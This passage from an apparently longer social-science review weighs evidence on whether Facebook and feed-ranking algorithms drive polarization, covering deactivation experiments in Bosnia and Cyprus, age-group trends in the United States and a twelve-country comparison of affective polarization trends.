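An experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina found an effect in the opposite direction. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) asked randomly chosen Facebook users to stay off the platform for a week in July 2019. The week included the annual remembrance of the 1995 Srebrenica genocide, when public discussion of the war intensifies. Regard for other ethnic groups was 0.24 SD lower among people who stayed off Facebook than in the control group, whereas the researchers had predicted it would be higher.

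The index of regard combined a feeling thermometer with questions about social distance, cooperation and the traits of people in other groups. It measured attitudes toward Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats, not political parties, and left out how people felt about their own group, so it is related to affective polarization but not the same thing.

With only 353 people in the final survey, the estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error implies an interval from about −0.45 to −0.03 SD, and an experiment of this precision could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 SD or more. The true effect could easily be much smaller than 0.24 SD. Also, after learning their assignment, more people in the group that had to leave Facebook failed to confirm in time that they would take part (92, compared with 64 in the control group). The two groups still looked similar on the traits measured, but those who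 refused to leave may have differed in unmeasured ways.

To explain their result, Asimovic and colleagues used census data to compare participants in towns with more and less ethnic mixing. Leaving Facebook lowered regard for other groups in the less mixed towns and had no detectable effect in the more mixed ones. People who left also reported spending more time with family and friends. In a town where nearly everyone belongs to the same group, they may have spent the week hearing about the war only from their own side, whereas Facebook would have given them at least some contact with other groups. This explanation is sensible, but the researchers thought of the comparison after seeing the main result.

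They later repeated the experiment in Cyprus (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023, *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*). Leaving Facebook had no significant overall effect on attitudes toward the other ethnic group. Among people who took part in 2021, however, the effect depended on how mixed their offline contacts were, in the same way as in Bosnia. There is now more support for the claim that the effect depends on offline contacts than for the claim that leaving Facebook makes people more hostile.

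Effects on knowledge have been more consistent across countries. Leaving Facebook lowered knowledge of the news by 0.19 SD in the 2018 American experiment and by 0.27 SD in Bosnia. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, found that Facebook also increased political knowledge during the 2022 French presidential election. So the mixed results on hostility probably don't mean that these experiments can't change anything. People's views of an opposing group may vary more with the country and the moment than their knowledge of recent events does.

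### An experiment in 23 countries

A much larger comparison is under way. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 8,000 people in 23 countries will reduce their social media use for two weeks. After pilots with 894 people in three countries, the researchers planned to collect the main data throughout 2026. They will measure attitudes toward other groups, exposure to hostility online, knowledge of the news and well-being. *Nature* accepted the plan before the main data collection, so publication won't depend on whether the results are striking. The researchers have kept the pilot results private because they want other people to predict the outcome.

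The experiment should estimate the average effect fairly well. With 8,000 people in two equal groups, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.06 SD, even without adjusting for earlier survey answers. In a single country with about 350 participants, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.3 SD, the same as in Bosnia. Comparisons between groups of countries will be more informative than any one country's result.

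This experiment won't isolate the effect of ranking either, because people who use less social media also see less of everything else on it. The planned country comparisons cover income, inequality and democracy, but not party systems or the news media, which matter more for the argument about why American polarization grew so fast.

Samet, Arriola and Matanock (2025) argue in *Social Media Alone Isn’t Making Us More Intolerant* that social media alone does not adequately explain what followed Facebook's abrupt arrival in Myanmar during the country's political transition. Critics have blamed Facebook's arrival for much of it.

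### Polarization grew fastest among older Americans

Long-term trends include effects that experiments leave out, such as spillovers, changes in what people write, and years of exposure. If social media were the main reason polarization grew, polarization should have grown most among the people who used social media most.

In *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) compared polarization trends across age groups, using American surveys from 1996 to 2012. They combined nine measures into an index, including the thermometer gap between the parties and the share of people who voted for the same party for president and Congress. The index rose by 0.18 points overall, by 0.38 among people aged 75 or older, and by only 0.05 among adults under 40. In 2012, fewer than 20 percent of the older group used social media, compared with 80 percent of the younger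 group.

The published version, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (2017), used eight measures of polarization and compared people older than 65 with those aged 18 to 39. In a summary for the Cato Institute (2017), the researchers report that the polarization index rose about twice as much among the older group over the 20 years to 2016, although that group used social media at about a third of the younger group's rate. Seven of the eight measures showed the same pattern.

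Young people who became more polarized online could have influenced older people, either directly or by pushing politicians and news organizations toward harsher positions. Boxell and colleagues accept this possibility but say these spillovers would have to be quite large compared with the internet's direct effect on young people.

A simple calculation suggests that their size is not the only problem. Suppose social media raises the index by b for each user, and by a further s for everyone, whether or not they use it. With the 2012 rates of use, and taking 20 percent for the older group, the index would rise by

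younger adults: 0.8b + s

older adults: 0.2b + s

Polarization would rise by 0.6b more among younger adults than among older ones, however large s was. A spillover that affects everyone equally therefore cannot explain why polarization rose more among older people. The spillover might affect older people more, perhaps because they watch more political television and social media has made that television harsher. Older users might also react much more strongly to social media than younger users do, or another cause might have affected mainly older people.

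This is good evidence that social media was not the main cause of the increase before 2016. It is much weaker evidence about ranking, because Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016 and the surveys compare people by internet use, not by how platforms ordered what they saw. The index also mixes feelings about parties with voting and opinions on issues.

*How Broadband Boosts Partisan Hostility*, by contrast, found that greater availability of broadband led to more partisan hostility in American surveys from 2004 and 2008. The study used differences in states' right-of-way rules, which affect where companies can lay cables, to separate the effect of broadband from other differences between places. Broadband that arrives in a county reaches respondents' neighbors too, so this comparison can include some local spillovers. But the surveys predate Twitter's ranked feed by at least eight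 years. The effect, if real, could come from partisan websites or other online news, and it could be too small to drive the national trend.

### Uneven trends in twelve countries

Social media spread through all rich democracies, so trends across countries offer another comparison. The following estimates show how fast affective polarization changed in twelve countries, using surveys that Boxell and colleagues collected, mostly from around 1980 to 2020.

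| Country | Degrees per decade | 95 percent interval | Surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.6 | 3.7 to 7.5 | 17 |
| Switzerland | 5.1 | −2.4 to 12.6 | 6 |
| France | 2.6 | −0.1 to 5.3 | 6 |
| Denmark | 2.1 | 1.2 to 3.1 | 12 |
| Canada | 1.5 | −0.7 to 3.8 | 11 |
| New Zealand | 1.4 | −1.8 to 4.6 | 10 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −7.3 to 6.7 | 6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −2.8 to 1.7 | 10 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −7.8 to 5.6 | 9 |
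| Norway | −1.5 | −3.4 to 0.5 | 10 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.8 to −0.2 | 10 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.3 to −3.1 | 42 |

In a 2020 version with nine countries, Boxell and colleagues concluded that causes more distinctive to the United States, such as racial divisions and partisan cable news, fit the pattern better than the emergence of the internet did. NBER's *Affective Polarization in the Wealthy, Democratic World*, a digest of that version, adds that internet access rose faster in the countries where polarization fell. In the twelve-country version, growth in the share of people getting news online had a weak or negative association with growing polarization. The strongest positive associations were with the nonwhite share of the population and with polarization among political elites.

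But much of the period in the table came before social media. After 2000, the estimated trend was upward in every country except Britain and Germany, though it was still steepest in the United States. This makes the contrast between countries less sharp and is closer to what we would expect if the internet had an effect everywhere.

The estimates are also uncertain. Only four of the twelve intervals exclude zero, and the results depend on which parties are compared. When Boxell and colleagues used only periods with the same two largest parties, Canada's trend changed from 1.5 degrees a decade to −3.3. Japan's became 23 degrees, based on just three surveys.

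### Could the same algorithm have different effects in different countries?

A falling trend doesn't show that platforms had no effect. Suppose recommendation algorithms widened the gap in both Sweden and the United States by 2 degrees over a decade. If other changes narrowed the Swedish gap by 5 degrees and widened the American one by 4, Sweden's gap would shrink by 3 degrees and America's would grow by 6, even though the algorithms had the same effect in both countries.

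The effects might also depend on a country's parties and media. If ranking increased the number of hostile posts by a fifth in every country, it would add 8 hostile posts for every 100 political posts where 40 were already hostile, but only 1 where 5 were. Ranking could then do more harm in a country with two bitterly opposed parties and partisan television than in one where rivals regularly govern together. This would fit the association with elite polarization, although elite polarization could just as well raise hostility on its own.

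How much politics people see matters too. According to *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025), social media interactions in most countries are not mainly with political actors or content. Americans also consider social media far more damaging than people in the other countries surveyed do. This opinion may partly explain why the debate so often treats the American experience as typical, but it is not evidence of harm.

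The reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. If an algorithm raises hostility only where politicians and broadcasters are already hostile, it is at most one contributing cause, and the differences between countries depend largely on the other conditions. Twelve countries are also too few to separate the effects of party systems, television, social media and their combinations. Some version of the argument could be made to fit almost any pattern of trends after the fact.

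To test this, researchers would need to make the same change to feeds in countries with different party systems. The feed experiments on affective polarization described so far all used American participants. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) cites the conflicting deactivation results from the United States and Bosnia as a reason not to assume that findings from one country apply in another. The studies in Bosnia and Cyprus suggest that local conditions can change the effect of leaving a platform, but those conditions were the ethnic mix of people's towns and offline contacts, not parties or television.

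Trends are also too imprecise to rule out effects as small as those in the experiments. The American gap grew by about 29 degrees between 1978 and 2020. A platform-wide effect of 2.1 degrees, as in the invented example, would be 7 percent of that growth. Even if the whole effect appeared in a single decade, it would be smaller than the 3.8-degree width of the interval around the American trend (3.7 to 7.5 degrees a decade).
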